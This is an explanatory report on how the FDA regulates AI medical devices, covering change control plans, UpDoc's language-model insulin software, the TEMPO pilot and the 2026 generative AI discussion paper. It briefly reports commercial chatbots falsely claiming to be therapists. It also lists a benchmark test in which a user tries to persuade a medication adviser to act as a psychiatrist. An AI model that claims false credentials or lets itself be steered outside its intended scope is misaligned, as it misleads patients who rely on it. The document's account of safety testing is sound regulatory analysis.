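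The FDA was already testing a different approach in its Software Pre-Certification pilot, which began in 2017. The pilot offered faster product reviews to developers that demonstrated what *A decade of review in global regulation and research* calls "organizational excellence". Nine companies took part. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, after concluding that it lacked the statutory authority to adopt the approach and that Congress would have to change the law. Harrison.ai's later petition would have similarly rewarded a company's record.

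Reviewing changes in advance fitted the existing law better. On 7 February 2020, the FDA granted De Novo classification to Bay Labs' Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. The agency also authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for the software.

Congress gave predetermined change control plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a change is consistent with an approved or cleared plan, the company doesn't need a PMA supplement or a new 510(k) for it. The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* allows the FDA to clear a plan in a 510(k) if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate with them. The first condition prevents a company from getting an inadequate product onto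 the market by promising to improve it later.

Section 515C covers PMA and 510(k) devices, with or without AI. For De Novo requests, the FDA relies on its general De Novo powers and expects to write suitable special controls. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* (section 892.2055) defines one device type as software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images and whose design must include planned changes under a PCCP. The classification dates from 24 February 2023, but the FDA did not publish the order until June 2026.

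The FDA issued draft guidance on plans for changing AI devices in April 2023 and finalized it in December 2024. The draft concentrated on machine learning, while the final version covers AI in general and adds a section on tracking different versions of a plan. Many of the other changes were minor, according to RAPS (2024).

The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) calls the December version "initial guidance", but that version was already final. The reissue seems to have changed little of substance. According to its summary, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends the same three-part plan for the same routes to market.

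### What a plan contains

The three parts come from FDA guidance, not the statute. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains each in detail.

The description of modifications lists each change the company wants to make, with the reason for it and how often it is likely to happen. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. "Retrain on more X-rays of the same kind to reduce false alarms" could qualify, but "improve the algorithm" is too vague. Other suitable changes include supporting new scanner models and improving performance in a subgroup of the patients the device already covers.

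The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** where new data will come from, how the company will establish the correct answers, and how it will keep test data away from the developers
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drop in performance
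- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance limits
- **Updating:** how the company will install the new version, revise the labelling, tell users and monitor the results

The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. For example, a company might plan to retrain its model for a new scanner and add a filter that removes noise from the images. Together, these changes could erase the faint line that reveals a collapsed lung, even if each might be harmless alone.

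The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the agency and the company can't resolve a problem with the plan, the agency may still authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan. After authorisation, changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

### Retraining a chest X-ray tool

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that radiologists read those images first. The FDA has authorised it for two X-ray machines, on which it detects 90% of cases. Hospitals are buying a third machine, on which it detects only 80%. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model for the new machine if the retrained version meets three limits:

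1. On the new machine, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must lie entirely above 85%.
2. On the new machine, the interval for specificity must also lie entirely above 85%.
3. On the old machines, the interval for the change in sensitivity since the original version must exclude a loss of 3 percentage points or more.

The company tests each retrained version on X-rays of 400 people with a collapsed lung and 800 without, all taken on the new machine. It also runs the original and retrained versions on the same X-rays of 600 people with a collapsed lung, taken on the old machines. The original version detects the collapsed lung in 540 of them.

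| Test | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, new machine | 364 of 400: 91% (88% to 94%) | 376 of 400: 94% (92% to 96%) |
| Specificity, new machine | 712 of 800: 89% (87% to 91%) | 712 of 800: 89% (87% to 91%) |
| Cases detected, old machines | 543 of 600 | 522 of 600 |
| Change since the original, old machines | +0.5 points (−1.2 to +2.2) | −3.0 points (−5.0 to −1.0) |
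| Result | Pass | Fail |

On the old machines, the first retrained version detects 15 cases that the original missed and misses 12 that the original detected. It passes all three tests, so the company can release it without a new submission. The company then updates the labelling, tells hospitals about the change and files the results in its quality records.

A year later, the company retrains the model again, using many more images from the new machine. This version performs better on the new machine than any earlier version, but on the old machines it misses 28 cases that the original detected and detects only 10 that the original missed. A company that tested only on the new machine would have released it. Under the plan, the company must record the failure and keep the first retrained version in use.

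If the plan allows it, the company could try again with a better mix of training images, but repeated attempts on the same X-rays would turn them into tuning data. The FDA asks companies that reuse test data how they will prevent this. It also allows a repeat test if the company shows that something unrelated to the plan, such as a faulty file transfer, caused the failure.

The company must also follow its protocol. If it had promised to confirm each collapsed lung with a CT scan but could get only radiologists' opinions of the X-rays, it would probably need a new submission even if the software met all three limits. The FDA reaches the same conclusion in an example about ventilator software whose maker had to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan.

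Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, received De Novo classification with a change plan in January 2024. Its maker has since retrained it under that plan, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity and, within a set margin, perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

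### What a plan cannot cover

Changes under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also thinks they should generally stay within its indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients the device is for. It may allow some changes to the indications, such as use with an additional piece of equipment, but says that most would be hard to assess in advance.

In the FDA's chest X-ray example, the software flags misplaced feeding tubes. A plan can cover making the software more sensitive and using it with additional X-ray machines. It doesn't cover a new function that detects collapsed lungs, even though that function was trained on the same images and is just as accurate. In other examples, a company needs a new submission to offer a skin analysis program directly to patients instead of doctors, or to use a heat-sensing camera that its plan didn't mention.

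Retraining sometimes gives software an ability that nobody planned. The FDA describes hospital software that detects when a patient is becoming unstable and, after retraining, can also predict instability before it begins. The company can't advertise the new ability under its existing plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

The main practical limit of these plans is probably that companies must foresee the changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, a paper on similar plans in European law, notes that makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate the changes they will want. A plan is also harder to follow when the company doesn't control the change, such as when a supplier updates the foundation model a product relies on.

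A significant change outside the plan likely needs a new submission. If a company departs from its plan without making one, its device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the Act, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, though estimates vary. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Almarie and colleagues found plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. In radiology, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint from April 2026, counted 34 AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025.

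These counts can't all be right if they measure the same thing. Almarie and colleagues' 28 devices from 2024 and the preprint's 22 from 2025 add up to 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. Errors in the FDA's public database may explain part of the discrepancy. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the database listed no plan even though the device's own summary described one. But Almarie and colleagues may also have counted too many. They found 15 radiology devices with plans in 2024, whereas the preprint's figures allow for only 12 in all the years before 2025.

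Use is probably growing, at least in radiology. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) in 2025, according to Carey, so the 22 in the preprint would be about 9% of the total. That is still a small share for the mechanism the agency recommended when it refused Harrison.ai's petition. Dabek and colleagues conclude that unidentified barriers remain. One may be that companies must design and justify tests for changes they might never make.

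Public descriptions of the plans vary in completeness. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the plans in the study by Dabek and colleagues had a public list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol and 72% an impact assessment. In the radiology preprint, the public summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8 for how well they documented each plan. None of the summaries stated how far performance would have to decline to trigger retraining, though the full plans that companies submit to the FDA may do so.

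### Whether small updates can add up to a new device

Critics worry that a series of permitted updates could produce a device very different from the one the FDA reviewed. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that keep learning, but it also applies to a model retrained every few months.

If each version only had to come within 3 percentage points of the one before, five updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. If the fifth update also has to come within 3 points of the original, its sensitivity can't fall much below 87%, provided the test is sound. This is a strong safeguard against gradual decline, but it is not required by statute.

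Under the U.S. Code, Congress also allowed only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan, to serve as a predicate for other products. A competitor can't compare its product with an updated version unless that version has since gone through its own 510(k). Without this rule, unreviewed changes could enter the chains of predicates that critics already distrust.

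Retrained software can improve on average while getting worse for some patients. In the chest X-ray example, the first retrained version was slightly more sensitive than the original on the old machines, but it missed 12 people whom the original had detected. If most of them were over 80, the software would have become worse for that group. The FDA asks companies how they will evaluate high-risk subgroups, but a modest decline in a small group could easily go unnoticed.

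The company also does the testing itself. It must keep the results, which FDA inspectors can examine, but it doesn't routinely send them to the agency before each update. When the company next files a submission for the device, the FDA wants a summary of the changes and the device's current performance. The agency does not intend to review again whether changes made under the plan were adequate. A company that never needs to file another submission may never have to provide that summary.

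Without a plan, a company can still make changes that it judges too small for a new 510(k), and those can add up too, with no acceptance limits that the FDA has reviewed. It can also leave a model alone while its accuracy declines. Even with its weaknesses, a specific plan that compares every version with the original is better than either. Those weaknesses are much more serious in a plan that allows many broad changes or compares each version only with its predecessor.

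Publishing the test results for each new version would make the safeguards easier to trust. The FDA already recommends that companies update the labelling, where appropriate, with the device's current performance and the data behind each change. For generative AI, the FDA suggests in its August 2026 discussion paper that companies could rerun benchmark tests on modified devices, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026).

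### Continuously learning devices

The FDA does not appear to have authorised a continuously learning AI device as of early December 2026. *AEGIS*, an October 2026 paper on overseeing adaptive medical AI, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation.

In its guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, depending on the device's risks and benefits and on the agency's experience with such plans. It suggests that companies set clear boundaries on what the software may change and encourages them to discuss their ideas with reviewers before filing.

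If the chest X-ray software updated itself every night, meeting the usual testing standards would be difficult. It would need a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses, some of which might take days to arrive. Learning from radiologists' reports would be quicker, but the software could learn the radiologists' mistakes too, including any that its own earlier answers had caused. It would also need an automatic test on independent data before each update took effect, and a way to return to the previous version. If each hospital's copy learned separately, a fault in one might never appear in the others.

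A company could start with a narrower plan, such as one that lets the software adjust the cut-off for an alert within a set range while the model that produces the score stays locked. The company could test the whole range before release, which it can't do for a model that may change in any direction.

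## Language-model products that have reached the FDA

A device that runs on a large language model can be hard to test even if its own software never changes, because a patient can type or say anything to a chatbot and its answer can be almost any text. A program that flags collapsed lungs, by comparison, takes one kind of image and gives one of two answers.

### Why the usual review fits them badly

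In its briefing for a November 2024 advisory meeting, the FDA wrote that testing every conceivable input to a language model would be unreasonable, and that a slight change of wording can produce a different response. A model might give a sound answer when a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, but not when the patient calls the ibuprofen "my usual headache pill."

Answers can also vary when the wording of the question stays the same. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice 2% of the time when asked a particular question. A tester who asks once has a 98% chance of missing the fault, and would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of catching it.

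Invented content makes it harder to say what a product is for. One of the FDA's examples is an app that tells people whether the literature reports an interaction between a herb and a drug. The agency generally doesn't enforce device requirements for a conventional version, because the risk is low. A generative version might make up an interaction or recommend a different herb and drug, which is treatment advice its maker never intended. The FDA classifies devices largely by intended use, so it has trouble classifying one whose maker can't define the limits of that use.

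A device maker often doesn't control the foundation model its product uses. Existing FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software holds the maker responsible for safety even though it has given up control over how the software it buys changes. The FDA may also want to know about the model's architecture and training, which the supplier may not disclose, and about settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

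These problems could also rule out the 510(k) route. Even if a generative device has the same intended use as a conventional predicate, the FDA thinks the new technology is likely to raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the device would need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

### The two advisory committee meetings

The FDA took these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice doesn't bind the agency, on 20 and 21 November 2024. It asked about three subjects:

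- **Evidence before sale:** what a company should disclose when the foundation model will change and little is known about its training data, whether it matters that a person checks the output, and which performance measures to use
- **Risk controls:** which new medical uses generative AI makes possible, and what governance, training or feedback systems those uses need
- **Monitoring after release:** how to detect a loss of accuracy, how to compare hospitals, and how to check a device that sends queries to a consumer AI service that is not itself a device

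The briefing also described a hypothetical chatbot that takes laboratory results, vital signs and a free-text account of the patient's situation, and returns possible diagnoses. Its developers might never have seen that combination of inputs. In another hypothetical example, two products share a foundation model. One finds tumour tissue in a biopsy image, and the other discusses the image and the pathology report with the user. A company can score the first against a pathologist's markings, as Paige did, but that score would not measure whether the second explains the report correctly.

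The performance measures that the FDA offered for discussion show that the methods were unsettled. For generated text, it mentioned perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words, and comparison with a reference text. Both can miss the errors that matter most to a patient. For example, a simple word-matching score would rate "There is no sign of a collapsed lung" and "There is a sign of a collapsed lung" as nearly identical because only one word differs. The FDA also suggested counting the errors and sorting them by type. This is closer to what a doctor would want to know, but it takes much more work because experts have to read the answers and agree on which errors are serious.

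The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices. Experts raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support, and William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. The health department has not said whether the FDA is writing a policy on generative AI in mental health. However, the FDA's device centre lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is working on this fiscal year.

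### UpDoc's insulin software

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route (K253281) on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the application. The 2024 median for AI devices on that route was about two months longer.

A health professional first enters a treatment plan, which includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by keypad, chat or voice. According to the FDA's decision summary, the cloud software has a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. The software calculates the insulin instructions from the plan's settings.

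Suppose the plan is to add two units whenever the average of three morning readings exceeds 130 mg/dL. A patient who takes 20 units and reports 145, 150 and 155 gets an instruction to take 22. The same readings always produce the same dose, however the patient words them. By default, a single adjustment can't exceed 20%, so this patient's next dose can't be higher than 24 units.

If a patient reports a symptom that the plan covers, UpDoc may change the dose, or it may lock and tell the patient to seek medical attention. If the plan doesn't cover the symptom, UpDoc always locks. The company's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), says that UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms.

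UpDoc is in Class II under 21 CFR 868.1890, "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", the lung-function regulation used for the InPen insulin calculator. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the FDA has also put software for treating burns under this regulation. The FDA probably grouped these products because they all put a patient's measurements into a formula and return a number. Once the FDA had accepted one dose calculator under the regulation, later ones could use it as a predicate.

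UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, which also calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes from a plan that a professional sets. Patients enter data into d-Nav by keypad. The company said the key differences included UpDoc's voice and chat entry, its handling of symptoms and its added safety instructions. It concluded that these differences raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness.

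UpDoc's classification affected how much evidence it needed. The regulation for stroke alerts lists detailed special controls, but section 868.1890, which covers UpDoc, sets out no comparable tests. The "Clinical Studies" entry in the FDA's decision summary is just "Not applicable". The company's evidence consisted of software testing, cybersecurity testing and studies of whether patients and professionals could use the product safely. The FDA rated the software documentation at the "major" level of concern on the old 2005 scale.

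The lack of a clinical study is easier to defend for the dosing rule than for the conversation. A professional chooses the rule, and engineers can check its arithmetic exhaustively. Innolitics argues that the greater risk is that the language model extracts the wrong facts from what the patient says. If a patient says "I was 110 when I got up and 180 after breakfast", a model that records 180 as the morning reading could raise the dose.

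The limit on each adjustment would reduce the harm from some of these errors. A missed symptom is more worrying, because the lock works only if the software records the symptom. If a patient mentions feeling "a bit wobbly" before lunch and the model classifies this as small talk, the software could raise the dose of someone whose blood sugar is already too low.

The FDA concluded from the usability studies that people could use the product without errors that would compromise safety. Those studies may well have tested spoken entries, but the public summary gives neither the number of participants nor an error rate. Ruling out occasional mistakes would require a large sample. Even if a company tested 1,000 spoken entries and found no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 0.3%, or about one wrong entry a year for a patient who makes one entry a day.

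An earlier randomised clinical trial of voice-based conversational AI for managing insulin prescriptions offers some indirect support. Stanford researchers ran it from March 2021 to December 2022, but UpDoc did not announce its platform until January 2024. Healthcare IT News reported at the time that the platform used several large language models, including GPT-4, according to Innolitics. The trial therefore can't show how accurately the product's current models understand patients.

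### What UpDoc may change without a new clearance

The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. Its decision summary announces six categories of change but lists five:

- default values and clinical definitions, including the maximum dose that a professional can set
- the insulin products that the software supports
- dosing features, such as adjusting for the carbohydrates in a meal
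- the interface, including new languages such as Spanish and Mandarin
- ways of entering data

Every automated test must pass before the company releases a change. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, always giving the same dose for the same data. Data from a new source must exactly match manually entered values.

These strict limits mostly concern the calculator. Neither public document lists replacing the language model as a permitted change, so if a supplier withdrew the model, its replacement might need a new 510(k). Supporting new languages also needs care if patients will speak them to the app, because a model that recognizes spoken numbers well in English may do worse in Mandarin.

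### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device

On 25 June 2026, UpDoc announced that it had received the first FDA clearance for software as a medical device with patient-facing large language models, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), a note by the law firm McGuireWoods. In September, a health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI device.

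The FDA's definition may reconcile the two statements. Its 2024 briefing defines a generative AI device as one in which generative models are "integral to the device's output or functionality". The FDA explains that the models must play a critical role in the device's primary functions or directly enable its output. UpDoc's primary function is to provide insulin instructions, which a fixed algorithm calculates, and a patient can type in the data without talking to the agent. On this reading, UpDoc contains a language model but is not a generative AI device.

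This explanation is an inference, since neither the FDA nor the health department appears to have explained how it classifies UpDoc. The choice of route supports the inference, because the FDA expected generative devices to have trouble showing equivalence to conventional predicates, yet it cleared UpDoc on the basis of a conventional dose calculator. But the definition can also be read the other way. A patient who uses the voice interface supplies the data and receives the instructions through the agent, so the model arguably does enable the output.

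The public record allows other explanations. Neither FDA document mentions a language model, and software can hold a simple conversation without one. Innolitics wrote on the day of the announcement that UpDoc might be referring to a newer clearance that was not yet public. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, treats the December clearance as the one UpDoc announced, and describes a product in which the language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm sets the dose.

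The label could matter a good deal if the FDA writes special requirements for generative AI devices, because a company could avoid them by keeping a fixed algorithm at the centre of its product, even if patients depended on a language model to use it. Exempting a safer design would be reasonable, provided reviewers still tested the language model's conversations with patients. The public documents don't show how thoroughly reviewers tested UpDoc's conversations.

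### Breakthrough designation for draft radiology reports

The FDA has given breakthrough designations to three generative AI products intended for more central tasks, according to MedTech Dive. Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners are each developing a feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, and Modella AI has a tool that analyses pathology images together with clinical data. In late November 2026, Harrison.ai announced a breakthrough designation for its own report-drafting software in a press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

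The FDA gives a breakthrough designation to devices that could provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The company gets more contact with reviewers and priority when it applies for authorisation, but it must still meet the usual legal standard before it can sell the device. As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any of these four products, or any other device it counts as generative AI.

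A draft report is much harder to score than an alert. The software might correctly describe an enlarged heart, overlook a small nodule and invent a rib fracture in one paragraph. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish between these errors, so the company would need to count missed and invented findings separately and weight them by how much harm they could cause.

The radiologist is supposed to correct the draft, but may check each statement in it without examining the X-ray for findings it leaves out. A reader study could test this by comparing the reports radiologists sign when they start from a draft with those they sign when they work without one.

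### TEMPO: use before authorisation

The FDA's Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot has let a few companies offer products to patients before the agency authorises those products for their intended use. The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that rewards providers for improving the health of people with chronic conditions. The FDA chose Dexcom as the first participant on 22 July 2026. Three more companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

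| Company | Intended patients | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | People with or at risk of diabetes and related conditions | Tracks glucose and nutrition, gives tailored guidance and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | Adults with stage 2 hypertension | Helps doctors and advanced practice nurses adjust blood pressure medication |
| Limbic | Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety | Provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent |
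| SonderMind | Adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety | Provides a smartphone app for use alongside therapy or medication |

Limbic's product is the clearest case of generative AI in the group. Dexcom's product shows how a new claim can change a product's legal position. Dexcom said its earlier wellness feature needed no premarket submission, but helping to screen for diabetes is a diagnostic purpose.

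The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* limits the pilot to US-based manufacturers whose devices support clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and do not present a potential for serious risk to patients. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten companies in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; more advanced forms of these diseases; chronic musculoskeletal pain; and depression or anxiety. MedTech Dive describes Limbic as based in London, and the FDA has not publicly explained how the company meets the requirement to be based in the United States. It may qualify through a US business.

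Participants can ask the FDA not to enforce the requirement for premarket authorisation or the rules on studies of investigational devices. They can also ask for relief from the regulations on informed consent and institutional review boards, the committees that normally approve research on people. The FDA decides which requests to grant for each device. Its examples of requirements it might not enforce don't include the duty to report adverse events. A company that offers its product for the same purpose outside ACCESS still needs authorisation.

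In return, each company collects data on how its product performs. The FDA suggests that applicants propose goals for patients' health, a statistical plan, a timetable for a later marketing submission, and interim reports, perhaps every six months, on adverse events and new risks. It expects participants to use these data to seek authorisation eventually. In *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the FDA warns that it has not yet evaluated the devices' effectiveness for the uses in the pilot.

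Limbic's patients have 20-minute therapy sessions over the phone. Clinicians review the sessions and each patient's progress, receive safety alerts in real time and can take over, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The company submitted more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed clinical studies. Its chief executive, Ross Harper, argues that existing rules predate generative AI and that the technology lets the same number of clinicians support many more patients.

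That is a serious argument, because many people would otherwise face a long wait or use a general chatbot with no clinician and no duty to report harm. Stored records also can't show how a patient will respond to a conversation they haven't had. Michelle Tarver, director of the device centre, said in the FDA's announcement that the pilot would generate the real-world evidence needed to ensure that such technologies benefit patients.

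The FDA reviews the material that participating companies submit, so it does check their safety limits. But critics object that the companies largely define those limits themselves, according to *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a post on the health technology blog Yesil Science. *Staying on TEMPO*, a note from another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, adds that the agency has not specified how much evidence a company needs to enter or what level of risk it considers serious.

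That line is particularly hard to draw for depression. SonderMind's app is not for people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic, or who have post-traumatic stress disorder, and Limbic's service also excludes several conditions. These exclusions help when a patient enrols, but someone with depression can become suicidal later. Safety then depends on whether the software detects the change and a clinician responds quickly.

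A small pilot could also miss a rare harm. If a product seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, a company with 500 patients would have about a 61% chance of seeing no case. Benefit would also be hard to measure. People often seek treatment when they feel worst, so many would improve over the next few months even without treatment. A company could mistake this recovery for an effect of its software unless it compares its patients with similar people who receive other care. The companies also have a financial interest in good results, because ACCESS pays for better outcomes.

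The case for early use is stronger for Cadence's tool than for Limbic's because a doctor or nurse can reject Cadence's suggested prescription changes before they affect the patient. Limbic's voice agent speaks to patients without that check. For products like Limbic's, the FDA could reasonably ask for a comparison group and publish the interim reports, since patients are taking on a risk that a premarket review would normally have examined first.

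## The FDA's 2026 proposals for generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might assess generative AI devices. According to the agency's introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not tell companies what evidence to include in future submissions. The agency also left open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper discusses. The proposals would apply only to software functions that count as devices.

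The FDA's discussion paper has 30 pages and 26 questions, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics is not neutral, since it prepares FDA submissions for clients and has argued for some of the paper's ideas since 2024. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 public comments, with widely varied advice.

### The risk grid

The FDA suggests rating each generative AI function on two axes. One describes what the software does. The other describes how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four positions on the first axis:

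- non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
- information that directs action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action

Assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of treatment orders count as action. Risk generally rises along both axes, so software that only gives advice can still carry high risk. The table shows how the FDA's own examples differ in their consequences.

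| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment of a stroke |

The FDA treats informing and directing as two ends of a continuum. Advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A chatbot that replies "people with your readings usually need a higher dose, so talk to your doctor" has still told the patient which way to change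 the dose, and the patient could act on that before seeing a doctor.

A conversation can also start with general information and end with instructions, so the FDA is considering whether to assess conversational products on realistic exchanges as well as single answers.

For software that tells people whether to seek care, the FDA would count both missed cases and false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and 20 of them need emergency care. A chatbot that sends everybody to hospital catches all 20 but also sends 980 people unnecessarily. One that correctly identifies 95% of the emergencies and 90% of the other cases misses one emergency and sends 98 people unnecessarily. If only missed emergencies counted, the first chatbot would get a perfect score. But unnecessary visits cost money, cause anxiety and take up staff time that other patients need. People may also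 stop trusting the warnings, including correct ones.

The user's knowledge could affect the rating too. The FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than the same software for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. It asks a similar question about generalists and specialists. Measurements and laboratory-type tests could also be rated higher on the consequences axis, even when they don't direct anyone to act, because users often can't check the result themselves.

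### Objections to the grid

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but argues that companies and reviewers would have no consistent basis for placing a product on either one. The Chamber agrees with the FDA about disclaimers but wants the agency to explain what does make an output directive, with worked examples from different areas of medicine. This is a fair complaint, because the FDA's examples don't show where information becomes a directive. "Your risk of a heart attack is 30%" sounds like information, but adding "which is dangerously high" is close to telling someone to see a doctor.

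The Chamber also warns against abrupt increases in requirements between neighbouring parts of the grid. If crossing a boundary doubled the cost of testing, companies would design their products to avoid crossing it rather than to address the risk.

The Chamber objects to treating patient-facing software as automatically riskier. It thinks the rating should depend on what safeguards stand between the output and a clinical decision, and it contrasts a tool that collects information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. But a patient who acts alone on medical advice usually has no such safeguard. This weakens the objection, because the Chamber's own test would often put software that gives such advice high on the grid.

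The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The grid fits that principle, but the principle does not help a company decide where its product belongs on the grid.

As Covington points out, the FDA has not said how the grid relates to Classes I to III. It also has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require. The Chamber argues that the grid should guide evidence and risk management without becoming a new classification system. That fits the statute, because a device's class does not depend on risk alone. IDx-DR, for example, works without a specialist but is in Class II.

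Lenz compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The match is loose, because autonomy affects whether anyone catches an error but not how often the software makes one. Leaving out the error rate makes sense if the grid is meant for deciding how much testing a product needs, since the company won't know the error rate until it has tested the product.

The grid also overlaps with the rules on clinical decision support. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA notes that asking whether users can evaluate an output for themselves is consistent with the statute's independent-review condition. Unlike the grid, the statutory condition helps determine whether software is a device at all, and the discussion paper does not change that policy. The Chamber wants the FDA to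 determine device status before applying the grid.

### A medication adviser on the grid

A hypothetical product shows how the proposals might work together. A company plans to sell a phone chatbot that runs on another company's foundation model and answers questions from adults who take several medicines. The chatbot is a device because it gives patients advice on treating their diseases, and the decision-support exclusion does not cover software for patients.

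Telling a patient what a tablet is for is non-directive, and a small mistake would probably do little harm. Telling a patient whether to take two blood-thinning tablets after forgetting one belongs much higher on the grid, because the answer directs action and a wrong one could contribute to a clot or serious bleeding.

In a conventional app, the company could put the two functions on separate screens and test them separately, but in a chatbot a patient can move from one to the other in a single message. The company would have to test the adviser for the riskiest exchange it could realistically have, or show that it reliably refuses to discuss missed doses. Refusing can also be risky, because the patient may then guess what to do.

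### Testing a device as medicine tests a doctor

The FDA suggests a "competency-based" approach for software that accepts almost any input, similar to the way medical students are assessed. Examiners can't test a student on every patient the student will meet, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills, and supervisors then watch the student at work. According to Innolitics, the agency cites three recent articles: Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026).

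The approach has two stages before release. The first is benchmarking, a large set of tests that involve no patient care, and the second is clinical confirmation under real or realistic conditions. In both, the company would test the finished product, including its instructions, safety filters and sources of information, because a foundation model can behave quite differently once built into a product.

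The FDA lists ten elements for benchmarking but does not expect all ten to apply to every device. The right-hand column gives invented tests for the medication adviser.

| Group | Element | Possible test for the medication adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | A patient on a blood thinner mentions black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, during a chat about diet |
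| Safety | Staying within scope | A user tries to persuade the adviser to act as a psychiatrist |
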